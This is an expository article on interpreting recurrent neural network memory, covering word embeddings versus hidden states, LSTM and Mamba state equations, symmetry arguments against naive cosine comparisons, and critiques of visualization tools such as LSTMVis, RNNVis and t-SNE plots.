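# Comparing hidden states of recurrent networks with word embeddings and across units

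## What recurrent networks store, and why the vectors cannot be compared directly

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers forward from each step to the next. When the sequence is a text, that vector is the network's only record of the earlier words. These networks set the standard in speech recognition, handwriting recognition and translation in the mid-2010s. Most large language models have since moved to transformers, which keep a separate record of every earlier word, but recurrence has returned in a newer family, the state-space models. Researchers want to know how a recurrent network's memory differs from the vectors for single words, what its individual numbers represent, and whether two separately trained networks store the same things. Directly measuring the similarity between two vectors is meaningless for most pairs because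 of the arithmetic that produces them.

### Word embeddings and the hidden state

A network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a vector, the word embedding. The embeddings form a table with one row per word, and the network looks up the same row wherever the word occurs, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Training usually adjusts this table along with the other weights, but developers can also use a ready-made table such as word2vec, as Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) point out in *LSTMVis*.

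Context enters through the recurrence. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, fed the activity of a network's hidden units back into the same units at the next step, which gave the network a memory. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as

h_t = f(W h_(t-1) + V x_t)

Here x_t is the embedding of the word at position t, and h_t is the hidden state, the vector passed to both the output and the next step. W is the matrix of learned recurrent weights, and V is the matrix of learned input weights. The function f acts on each number separately; Ming and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each coordinate of h_t is a unit. Because h_(t-1) already depends on every earlier word, the same word produces a different hidden state in each context, while its embedding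 stays fixed.

A language model predicts the next word from the hidden state h_t. It multiplies h_t by an output matrix U, which has one row u_k for each word k in the vocabulary. The score of word k is the dot product of u_k and h_t (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

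The usual measure of success at this task is perplexity. For a text of T words, where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came at position t,

perplexity = (1/p_1 × 1/p_2 × … × 1/p_T)^(1/T)

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product of their inverses is 16 and the perplexity is the square root of that, 4, the same as for a uniform guess among four words. Lower perplexity is better, and a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size. The language model in *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) has a vocabulary of 14,787 words and a perplexity of 66.5 on held-out text, far below that of a uniform guess. Perplexities are comparable only between models that share a test text and a vocabulary.

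### The two vectors of an LSTM

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network avoids much of this difficulty with a memory cell that can hold its content over many steps. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, treat this cell as the design's central idea. Without the optional "peephole" connections from the cell to the gates, one step runs as follows.

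| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f h_(t-1) + V_f x_t + b_f) |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i h_(t-1) + V_i x_t + b_i) |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o h_(t-1) + V_o x_t + b_o) |
| Candidate content | g_t = tanh(W_g h_(t-1) + V_g x_t + b_g) |
| Cell state | c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t |
| Hidden state | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) |

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the b terms are learned constants, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each gate is therefore a vector of values between 0 and 1, one per unit. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell content is kept. If it stays at 0.99, about 37% of a stored value remains after a hundred steps, compared with about 0.1% after ten steps if it stays at 0.5. The input gate sets how much of the new candidate content enters the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the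 cell content passes into the hidden state.

The earliest LSTMs had no forget gate, so they carried the cell's content from one step to the next without scaling it down. Greff and colleagues later compared eight variants of the standard design, each with one change, over 5,400 training runs. They found that the forget gate and the tanh between cell and output were the most critical components.

The output gate controls how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state. If a unit's cell holds 2.0 and its output gate is at 0.01, its hidden state is 0.01 × tanh(2.0), or about 0.0096, and the unit would look empty to anyone who looked only at the hidden state. According to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015), this lets the cell keep information that is irrelevant to the current output but may matter later. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) similarly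 describes the hidden state h as a "fast" state that the network recomputes completely at every step, and the cell state c as a "slow" one that keeps part of its old value. Both vectors are carried to the next step, and the literature doesn't name them consistently. Strobelt and colleagues, for example, use "hidden states" for either, and found the cell states easier to work with.

### Mamba and the residual stream

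State-space models such as Mamba drop the function f from the recurrence. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the core of one Mamba block schematically as

s_t = A_t s_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t

The recurrent state s_t is the block's memory. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t writes the current input into the state, C_t reads the state out, and D_t passes the input directly to the output. These parameters have the subscript t because Mamba computes them partly from the current token (a word or piece of a word), so what it keeps depends on what it is processing. The input to the block is x_t, which is not the word embedding itself.

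Besides the recurrent state, the network has a residual stream, a vector for each token that starts as the token's embedding. Every block takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. The Mamba-2 model that Wang and Reid study has 64 blocks and a residual stream of 2,560 numbers per token. Each vector in the stream belongs to one token position, whereas each block's state compresses the whole text so far. Information about earlier words reaches the stream only because the blocks read it out of their states and add it.

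*Mamba-3* (2026) introduces complex-valued state transitions and a version with several inputs and outputs per recurrence. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 combines Mamba-2 layers with the attention layers of a transformer. In such a hybrid, the recurrent states are only part of the memory, because the attention layers keep their own cache of earlier tokens.

### Why the cosine between an embedding and a hidden state is arbitrary

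The standard measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine is undefined for vectors with different numbers of coordinates, such as an embedding with 300 and a hidden state with 650. If an embedding and a hidden state have the same number of coordinates, their cosine can be computed, but it is usually meaningless.

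In a simple recurrent network, the embedding affects the rest of the computation only through the product V x_t. For any invertible matrix R, replacing every embedding x with Rx and the input weights V with V R⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged, because V R⁻¹ R x = V x. The embeddings change, but every hidden state and prediction stays the same.

For example, a word might have the embedding (1, 0) when the hidden state is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.6. If we rotate all the embeddings by 90 degrees counter-clockwise and apply the inverse rotation to V, the word's embedding becomes (0, 1) and the hidden state doesn't change, so the cosine becomes 0.8. A rotation of about 53 degrees would have given a cosine of 1, and one of about 143 degrees a cosine of 0. A researcher could therefore obtain any cosine from -1 to 1 without changing the network's predictions.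 The same is true of an LSTM if all four input matrices absorb the inverse rotation.

A rotation preserves the angles between embeddings, but most other invertible maps do not. For example, stretching the first coordinate tenfold turns the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, into (10, 0) and (6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.99. Dividing the first column of V by ten cancels the change, so the rest of the network is unaffected. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) makes the general point that common training objectives determine embeddings only up to an invertible map, while only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) raises the same problem for learned embeddings whose dot products are well defined.

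*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the fault lies in training objectives that leave the angles unconstrained, and that the freedom to rescale disappears once all embeddings must have length 1. This is a fair defence of comparing embeddings with one another, but it doesn't justify comparing them with a hidden state, because the example above used only a rotation, which keeps every length at 1.

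In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible map to the hidden vectors of trained image classifiers and put the inverse into the final layer. On a small network for handwritten digits, all predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The mean Jaccard overlap (shared neighbours divided by all distinct neighbours in both lists) between each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after the map was 0.72. This corresponds to roughly eight shared neighbours out of ten, so the turnover is nearer 16% than the 28% or so that Cain reports. A convolutional network on colour photographs gave almost the same overlap.

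There is evidence that training does not settle on shared coordinates in practice. The model multiplies the output matrix U by the final hidden state, so the rows of U are in that state's coordinates, and comparing the input and output tables is a reasonable test. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, made this comparison in OLMo-1B, a transformer with separate tables. The mean cosine between a token's input and output vectors was 0.01. It rose to 0.44 after the best-fitting rotation and to 0.57 after the best-fitting linear map. The two tables thus hold related information in unrelated coordinates. For this reason, researchers mostly compare internal vectors indirectly, through text, neighbour lists, predictions, derivatives or interventions.

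### The exception: tied embeddings

Some language models use weight tying, in which the embedding table also serves as the output matrix U. The dot product of a word's embedding with the final hidden state is then that word's score, apart from any constant the model adds. The rotation trick fails in a tied model because rotating the embeddings also rotates the rows of U. The scores would change unless the hidden state rotated too, which the function f generally prevents.

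When the input and output embeddings are tied, comparing a hidden state with a word's embedding scores that word as the next word, not as the word the network has just processed. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, observe that words seldom occur twice in a row, and that their models gave the current word a probability close to zero. A low score for the current word therefore shows that the model does not predict a repetition, but is little evidence about whether its memory retains information about that word. Only the differences between scores affect the prediction. Adding the same vector to every embedding shifts all scores equally, and a constant in the input layer can cancel the effect on the network's input, so the softmax output stays the same even though the cosine between a hidden state and an embedding changes.

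The exception does not cover the cell state of an LSTM either, because the model never multiplies c_t by the output table. Suppose the cell state is (3, 0.5) and the output gates are (0.02, 0.9), which makes the hidden state about (0.02, 0.42). Dot products with the cell state rank a word with embedding (1, 0) above a word with embedding (0, 1), at 3 against 0.5. The model computes its scores from the hidden state, which reverses the order, at 0.02 against 0.42. In a stacked LSTM, the exception also does not cover the lower layers' hidden states. It does not cover the top layer's either if the model has an extra projection before the output, as one of Press and Wolf's variants does.

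Tying the input and output embeddings became popular because it works well in recurrent models. On the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of news text, it lowered the test perplexity of Press and Wolf's large LSTM from 78.4 to 74.3 and cut its parameters from 66 million to 51 million. To see how tying changes the embeddings, Press and Wolf computed the cosine between every pair of words in each table and correlated these cosines across tables, a comparison that rotating a table does not affect. In their untied LSTMs, the input and output tables were barely correlated (0.13 in the small model, 0.16 in the large one). The tied table resembled the untied output table (0.65 and 0.77) much more than the untied input table (0.31 and 0.45). They attribute this to each training step updating every output row but only the current word's input row. Lopardo and colleagues found that tied tables in modern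 transformers also resemble output tables more, and traced this to output gradients that dominate early in training.

A tied embedding thus mainly describes the contexts in which a word comes next. Whether a model ties its embeddings has to be checked case by case. Qwen3 ties its tables in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep them separate.

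### Why unit 7 in one network need not match unit 7 in another

The units of a hidden layer have no natural order. Strobelt and colleagues abandoned an early design that showed the hidden state as a strip of coloured cells, partly because it drew attention to neighbouring units even though the model does not use the units' order.

Reordering the units of a recurrent layer leaves its predictions unchanged if the weights are reordered to match. If P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the coordinates of a vector, the reordered network uses P W Pᵀ in place of W, P V in place of V, and U Pᵀ in place of U, where Pᵀ restores the original order. If the old hidden state at one step was h and the new one is P h, then the sum inside f at the next step is the old sum in the new order. Since f treats every coordinate alike, the next hidden state is also the old one reordered, and the same holds at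 every later step. The output matrix undoes the reordering, so the predictions match exactly. Unlike in an ordinary layer, the rows and columns of W must take the same permutation because the units feed themselves, as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) sets out. In an LSTM, the same permutation must apply to the rows of all four input matrices, the rows and columns of all four recurrent matrices, the biases and the columns of the next layer's input matrices, according to *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024). A layer of 200 units, the size of Press and Wolf's small model, has about 8 × 10³⁷⁴ equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights determine which one training arrives at.

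The sign of a tanh unit is also arbitrary. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into a unit reverses its activity, and reversing every weight out of it cancels the effect. A short derivation in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) confirms this. The same holds for an LSTM's cells if the flip reverses the cell's candidate content and leaves its gate values unchanged. A cell that goes to +1 inside quotation marks in one network may therefore go to −1 in another network that does the same thing.

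*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves that two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units can compute the same function only if their units match up to order and sign. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends related reasoning towards recurrent networks, with the added condition that the matching must be the same at every time step. These results apply to networks that compute the same function, but two networks trained from different starting points compute only similar ones, so a perfect match of units may not exist. Differences in order and sign still matter in practice. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines recurrent networks trained to control different robots. Averaging the weights directly tends to fail because it mixes units with different roles. The paper's method lines up the units first,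 and it beat the baselines by more than 50%.

### Why a single unit may still mean something

Hidden states cannot rotate as freely as word embeddings because of the function f. If they could, there would be little point in studying one unit, because a rotation would spread its content over all the others. Two tanh units and a rotation by 45 degrees show the effect of f. Inputs of (2, 0) give activities of (0.96, 0), while the rotated inputs (1.41, 1.41) give (0.89, 0.89). A matrix placed after the tanh could convert the first result into the second. Because matrix multiplication is linear, the same matrix would turn the activities for (1, 0), which are (0.76, 0), into (0.70, 0.70), but the correct values are (0.61, 0.61). No matrix gives the correct values in both cases, so the rotation changes what the network computes.

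In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which linear maps each function allows. The logistic function allows only reorderings. The ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, allows reordering and positive rescaling. With no function, any invertible map is possible. Cain's claim that hidden vectors are defined only up to an invertible map is therefore limited. It holds if an extra matrix can be inserted after f, as in Cain's experiments, but the ordinary weights of a recurrent network cannot produce the same effect.

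Elementwise functions therefore give individual units a special status, which researchers call a privileged basis. The effect should be especially strong in the cell of an LSTM, because each coordinate has its own forget gate controlling how much of its content carries forward. Training does not necessarily take advantage of this. In image networks, Godfrey and colleagues found that single units were easier to interpret than rotated mixtures of units only when the layer ended in a ReLU. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) warns that features often fail to line up with units even where a privileged basis exists. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also gives mixed evidence, finding that the choice of basis affects performance but that no unique basis is necessary for it.

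The coordinates of a state-space model's recurrent state are much less constrained, because no elementwise function is applied between s_(t-1) and s_t. For any invertible P, replacing s_t with P s_t leaves the outputs unchanged if A becomes P A P⁻¹, B becomes P B and C becomes C P⁻¹. *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) states this for fixed matrices, and *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) includes the case where the matrices vary with the input. Actual models restrict the choice of P somewhat. Mamba-1, for instance, keeps A_t diagonal, and most choices of P would break that form.

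The residual stream should in theory have arbitrary coordinates too, since the blocks read from it and add to it through linear maps. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some coordinates are special in trained transformers. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Mamba's stream has the same additive form, so training may well make some of its coordinates special in a similar way.

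## Plots of unit activity over text

The elementwise functions in a recurrent network make each unit somewhat meaningful on its own, so a simple way to study the memory is to track one unit's activity while the network reads. This avoids the problem of coordinates, because the researcher compares the unit with the text instead of with another vector. A unit whose activity is high inside quotation marks and low outside them is presumably related to quotation, whatever its number or sign. The best-known plots of this kind date from 2015, and interactive tools that search a whole corpus for similar activity followed within two years.

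### Colouring text by the value of one cell

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). Both texts contain structures with exact boundaries, such as quotations, comments and lines, so it is easy to see whether a unit's activity follows them. The networks received each character as a vector with a 1 in that character's place and 0s elsewhere, so they had no learned embeddings.

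Each plot showed tanh(c) for one cell of a trained LSTM at every step through some text, with each character coloured from red (−1) to blue (+1). One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside strings and comments, or inside the parentheses of an if statement. Another cell's activation grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

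Since tanh(c) leaves out the output gate, the colour also shows content that the LSTM is storing but not currently outputting. But tanh compresses large values. Cells holding 2 and 5 look almost equally blue because their tanh values are 0.96 and 0.9999, even though 5 would take about nine steps to decay to 2 with a forget gate of 0.9.

The quotation cell worked over a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100 characters and so gave the network no direct signal about dependencies that long. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

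Their gate measurements are consistent with this. They counted how often each gate's value was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which lets their cells hold content for long periods, and no forget gate was consistently below 0.1. No output gate was consistently open or closed, so a plot of hidden states would show gaps even for a cell that held its content throughout.

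The network's predictions also suggest that it keeps track of these structures. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters. On the Linux code, it was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back. Its advantage grew as that distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly declined. The LSTM must therefore carry information from further back than 20 characters, but this doesn't show that it uses the plotted cells, because other units may hold the same information and only ablation can test whether a plotted cell matters.

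It is also hard to know how typical these cells are. The paper doesn't give the share of interpretable cells, though Karpathy's informal estimate was about 5%. The best *War and Peace* LSTM had 1,536 cells in three layers of 512, so 5% would be about 77 cells. The published plots show a handful, chosen because they are easy to read. Checking 1,536 cells against many possible patterns in a short excerpt will produce some matches by chance.

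A better test would choose the cell using one text and score it on another, for instance by how often it is on inside quotations and off outside them. The score needs a baseline, because if 30% of the characters are inside quotations, a cell that never switches on classifies 70% of all characters correctly. The paper shows coloured excerpts but no such scores.

A single-unit plot can also miss information that is spread across several units. Sometimes one unit does track position. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) illustrates heat maps with a unit that follows the position in the sentence. But in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer from Anthropic, represents the number of characters in a line on curved, low-dimensional surfaces within a larger space.

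A plot of a single unit can miss a count that is stored across several units. Suppose a network stored the count as an angle, with the cosine in one unit and the sine in another. The cosine unit would have the same value 10 characters into the circle and 10 characters before its end. Neither unit would look like a counter, although the two together would determine the count exactly.

### Heat maps of whole phrases

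A researcher can also plot all the units for a short phrase, instead of following one unit through a long text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, using networks trained to judge sentiment on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences with a sentiment label for every phrase. The networks had 60 units, and the LSTM classified sentences as positive or negative with 87.0% accuracy. The researchers drew each phrase as a row of 60 coloured bars, one for each coordinate of its final vector.

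Intensifiers such as "so much" and "incredibly" strengthened a few of the bars. Negation reversed the sign of some others, though less clearly. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that particular units specialise in negation and intensification, but it comes from a small number of selected phrases.

They also plotted the LSTM's output after every word of two sentences joined by "though", and the difference between the two. The difference shrank at the final words, "interesting" and "boring". They concluded that the two clauses compete, with the stronger one dominating, and that "though" does not simply make the second clause take on the sentiment of the first.

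Many units stayed near zero in these plots, which was interpreted as a sign that the network had more units than it needed. This inference is unreliable partway through a sentence, because a closed output gate also keeps a unit's activity near zero.

Another plot in the paper can mislead readers about which words matter to the classification. Li and colleagues computed how sensitive the class score was to small changes in each word's embedding. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple recurrent network was sensitive only to the second clause. Yet it classified the whole sentence as very negative and confidently classified the second clause alone as positive. The first clause must have decided the outcome, although small changes to its word embeddings hardly affected the score.

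### t-SNE plots and their distortions

Li and colleagues also plotted the phrase vectors with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. As expected, "not good" and "not nice" appeared among the negative words, but "not bad" also fell closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Adding "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence towards the negative region, while adding a concession to a sentence that began with "I hate" hardly moved it.

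Li and colleagues concluded that the network does not apply one fixed transformation for "not" and that it captures an asymmetry familiar from linguistics. But the average of the embeddings of "not" and "bad" might well lie near the negative words too. The plot would have to include such averages to show that the recurrence is responsible.

The distances in such a plot also need care. t-SNE first converts the distances d_ij between the original vectors into affinities:

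p_(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

The affinity p_(j|i) is high if point j is close to point i relative to the other points. The width σ_i is set separately for each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This number, called the perplexity, is a setting of the plot and is unrelated to a language model's error. The method then searches for positions on the plane that give similar affinities under a second formula.

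Adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the affinities given by the first formula, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²). Suppose that squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 9 between them, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 99 gives squared distances of 100 and 108, or distances of 10 and about 10.4. The clusters have almost disappeared, but the affinities and the plot are the same.

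Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce any clustered t-SNE plot. They also show that adding one point at the centre of a high-dimensional data set can destroy the clusters in its plot, and that distant outliers often appear inside a cluster.

The plots still have some value despite these results. The weakly clustered data in the proof keep the original order of distances, so each point's nearest neighbours stay the same, although the plot is misleading about how far apart the groups are. The construction may also need almost as many dimensions as there are points, far more than 60 for a large set of phrases. According to Bergam and colleagues, earlier work proved that t-SNE does display clusters in the data if they are round and well separated. A sensible way to check the position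 of "not bad" is to measure distances between the original vectors. Li and colleagues also see the asymmetry in their heat maps, which involve no projection, so it has some independent support.

*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (2021) shows how t-SNE distorts the distances between hidden states in an actual recurrent network. Its main example is an LSTM with 100 units that classifies film reviews with 85% accuracy. The tool uses t-SNE to plot the hidden state after every word, colours each point by the prediction the model would make if the review stopped there, and joins the points of one review into a path. A histogram beside the plot shows the true distance between successive states. In one review, a line that looked like a large jump represented a smaller change than another line in the same path.

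The colours are more reliable than the distances because they come directly from the model's output. In the same review, the prediction jumped to strongly positive when the model read the name of an actress, although nothing earlier in the sentence was favourable. This jump revealed an undesirable bias, and detecting it did not depend on the t-SNE projection.

### LSTMVis: searching for passages with the same active units

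Strobelt and colleagues built LSTMVis so that users could look for more examples of a pattern instead of judging it from one excerpt. They abandoned an early design that used heat maps, which were hard to read with many units and relied on colour, a poor way to show exact values. The final version draws each unit as a line, with the words along the horizontal axis and the unit's value on the vertical axis.

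The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold ℓ. A unit is "on" at a word if its value is at least ℓ, and the tool selects the set S₁ of units that are on at every word of the phrase. In one demonstration, the user marks "a little prince" with a threshold of 0.3 and then raises it to 0.6, which leaves fewer units. The user can also require the units to be off just before or just after the phrase. This removes units that are always high and so aren't specific to the phrase.

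The tool then searches the rest of the text. For each candidate passage, it finds the set S₂ of units that are on throughout and counts how many of them are also in S₁. It ranks the passages by this overlap and breaks ties in favour of passages with fewer additional units on. If S₁ contains units 4, 17 and 60, a passage with exactly these three on ranks first, followed by one with these three and ten others on, then one with only units 4 and 17 on. The tool displays the top 50 passages, and the user can colour their words by part of speech or another annotation to see what the passages have in common.

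The LSTM equations suggest why Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with than hidden states, which they do not explain. Suppose a cell holds 1.5 over three words while its output gate takes the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The hidden state is then about 0.81, 0.09 and 0.72. The cell state stays above a threshold of 0.3 for the whole phrase, but the hidden state falls below it at the second word, so the tool would not select the unit.

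The threshold is also a problem because it counts only high positive values as on. A unit that stays at −0.9 throughout the phrase is treated as off. But signs are arbitrary, and the tool would select the same unit in an equivalent network where its value was +0.9. We can therefore expect LSTMVis to miss about half of the units that mark a phrase with a strong value. Applying the threshold to absolute values would help if the tool also required matching passages to have the same signs.

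As a first test, Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM on an artificial language of nested parentheses and digits, with at most four levels of nesting. They marked an opening parenthesis and the digit 4 at the deepest level, and the units selected from this span were also on in other places at that level. Each digit equals the current nesting level, so a unit could follow the level partly by copying the last digit. However, the units were also on inside an empty pair of parentheses, where there was no digit to copy, which is better evidence that the network was counting nesting levels.

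The second test used ordinary English. The model was a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained on the Penn Treebank to predict the next word. When the user marked the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", all the displayed matches were noun phrases, and they started with different words. Marking "has invited" mostly produced other verb phrases.

Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can only suggest hypotheses, so they checked this one separately. They computed the set of active units for every annotated phrase of more than one word and projected these sets onto a plane with principal component analysis (PCA). Noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups. Unlike t-SNE, PCA is a linear projection that can shrink distances but not increase them, so points that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in the original space.

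The result doesn't show how much of the distinction comes from the network's memory. Noun phrases and verb phrases contain different kinds of words, and the embeddings of those words might separate the two groups just as well. Strobelt and colleagues did not run the same projection on the embeddings. A stronger test would use words such as "offer", which can be a noun or a verb, because the embedding is the same in both uses, so any separation must come from the context.

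Units were easier to interpret in more regular data. Strobelt and colleagues trained another LSTM on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some single units switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when its length varied. In the text and DNA models, the researchers could rarely interpret single units, apart from a few that followed quotation marks, brackets or commas. The cells in the 2015 plots followed similar structure, which suggests that those plots show what single units can do in favourable cases but are weak evidence about the rest of the memory.

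The tool has also helped with debugging. A researcher who was using a network to predict where proteins bind to DNA noticed that one layer was using very few of its units and that another had artefacts from a badly aligned component. Neither discovery required interpreting any single unit.

With more than about 500 units, the display becomes difficult to read as a whole. The team tried to simplify it automatically by pruning units or reducing dimensions, but found the results harder to interpret because they were no longer directly connected to the data. The website had about 19,500 page views in its first 300 days. Only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the data sets from the introductory video. These figures show interest in the tool but don't measure whether people drew correct conclusions from it.

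### RNNVis: the expected response to a word

LSTMVis starts with a phrase and searches for other passages that switch on the same units. Ming and colleagues instead measure how much each word changes each unit. In their experiments, a word generally changed almost every unit, and a unit could respond strongly to many words. Plotting only a few readable units would therefore leave out most of the network's memory.

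Their tool, RNNVis, summarises the connection between a word and a unit by the expected response. If a word w occurs N_w times in a text, its expected response in unit i is

s_i(w) = (1/N_w) Σ (h_(t,i) − h_(t−1,i))

where the sum runs over all positions t at which w occurs. This is the average change in the unit when the network reads the word. To explain a unit, RNNVis lists the words with the largest responses, whether positive or negative.

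Ming and colleagues justify the use of changes with a short derivation. If the hidden state starts at zero, the final state h_T is the sum of all the changes Δh_t. The exponentiated score of class k is therefore a product with one factor per word:

exp(u_k · h_T) = exp(u_k · Δh_1) × exp(u_k · Δh_2) × … × exp(u_k · Δh_T)

If the change at one word has a dot product of 0.7 with u_k, that word roughly doubles the exponentiated score. For an LSTM, RNNVis instead uses the changes in the cell state, because the cell holds the long-term memory. The product formula does not apply to these changes, because the cell state passes through the tanh and the output gate before it affects the score.

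Averaging works well if a word has a similar effect everywhere. If a unit changes by +0.6, +0.4 and +0.5 at three occurrences of a word, the expected response is 0.5, which describes all three. If it changes by +0.7, −0.6 and −0.1, the average size of the change is almost the same (0.47), but the direction depends on the context. The changes therefore cancel, giving an expected response of 0, and the word appears to have no effect on the unit. Such units are especially relevant to the difference between a hidden state and an embedding, since a fixed embedding cannot by itself explain why the direction changes.

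The measure also includes any loss of old content in the current word's response. Suppose a cell holds 2.0 and the forget gate falls to 0.5 at a word that writes nothing new. The cell drops to 1.0, so the word's response at that position is −1.0. A word that regularly clears a cell can therefore look the same as one that writes a negative value into it, and the gate values are needed to tell them apart.

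RNNVis partly compensates for the averaging by showing the full distribution of responses to a selected word. In an LSTM with 600 units per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar distributions across the units, while the preposition "for" produced a very different one. In a smaller LSTM, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

The plots do not establish the claim by Ming and colleagues that similarities of this kind come from the way the model updates its memory and not only from similar word embeddings. If two words have nearly the same embedding, the product V x is nearly the same for both, so almost any network will respond to them similarly. Supporting the claim would require a pair of words whose embeddings differ more than the network's responses to them, after allowing for the different scales of embeddings and responses.

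### Grouping words and units together

A table of expected responses for thousands of words and hundreds of units is too large to read. Ming and colleagues treat it as a graph whose nodes are words and units. The weight of the link between a word and a unit is the unit's expected response to that word. They use spectral co-clustering to group the words and units at the same time.

The standard version of this method first rescales each entry of the table by its row and column totals, so that words or units with large responses do not dominate. It then computes the leading singular vectors of the rescaled table, which give every word and unit coordinates in the same low-dimensional space. Finally, an ordinary clustering algorithm groups nearby points. If prepositions mainly affect one set of units and modal verbs another, each class of words should end up in the same cluster as the units it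 affects.

In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, one word cluster contained "with", "for", "by" and "as", and another contained "would", "could", "should" and "will". A third mixed adjectives and determiners with possessives such as "her" and "its", all of which tend to come before a noun. The model had received no grammatical labels. But embeddings from a next-word model often group words in similar ways, so the clusters do not show that the grammatical information comes from the recurrent memory.

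The display simplifies the table further by drawing one link between each cluster of words and each cluster of units. The link's width depends on the average of the units' expected responses to the words. Positive and negative responses can cancel here too. If a cluster contained one unit with a response of +0.5 to "buy" and another with −0.5, their average would be zero, although both units respond to the word. Since the signs are arbitrary, cancellation could weaken a link in one network and leave it strong in an equivalent one.

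### Comparing a simple network, a GRU and an LSTM

RNNVis describes units by the words that affect them, so it can compare networks whose units do not match. Ming and colleagues trained five two-layer models on the Penn Treebank, including a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network. A GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM that has no separate cell state and uses a gate to mix the old hidden state with new content.

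| Model | Units per layer | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 600 | 123.3 | 119.9 |
| GRU | 600 | 119.1 | 116.4 |
| Small LSTM | 200 | 118.6 | 115.7 |
| Medium LSTM | 600 | 96.2 | 93.5 |
| Large LSTM | 1,500 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

With 600 units per layer, the LSTM performed much better than the other two. Even the LSTM with 200 units was slightly better than the simple network with 600, so the number of units does not explain the difference.

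Expected responses were much stronger in the simple network than in the medium LSTM. When both models read a sentence about a company offering shares, the simple network changed its memory heavily at most words, while the LSTM's changes were sparser. Ming and colleagues suggest that updating its memory less helps the LSTM remember over long distances. Consistent with this, Karpathy and colleagues found that several forget gates stay above 0.9 almost all the time.

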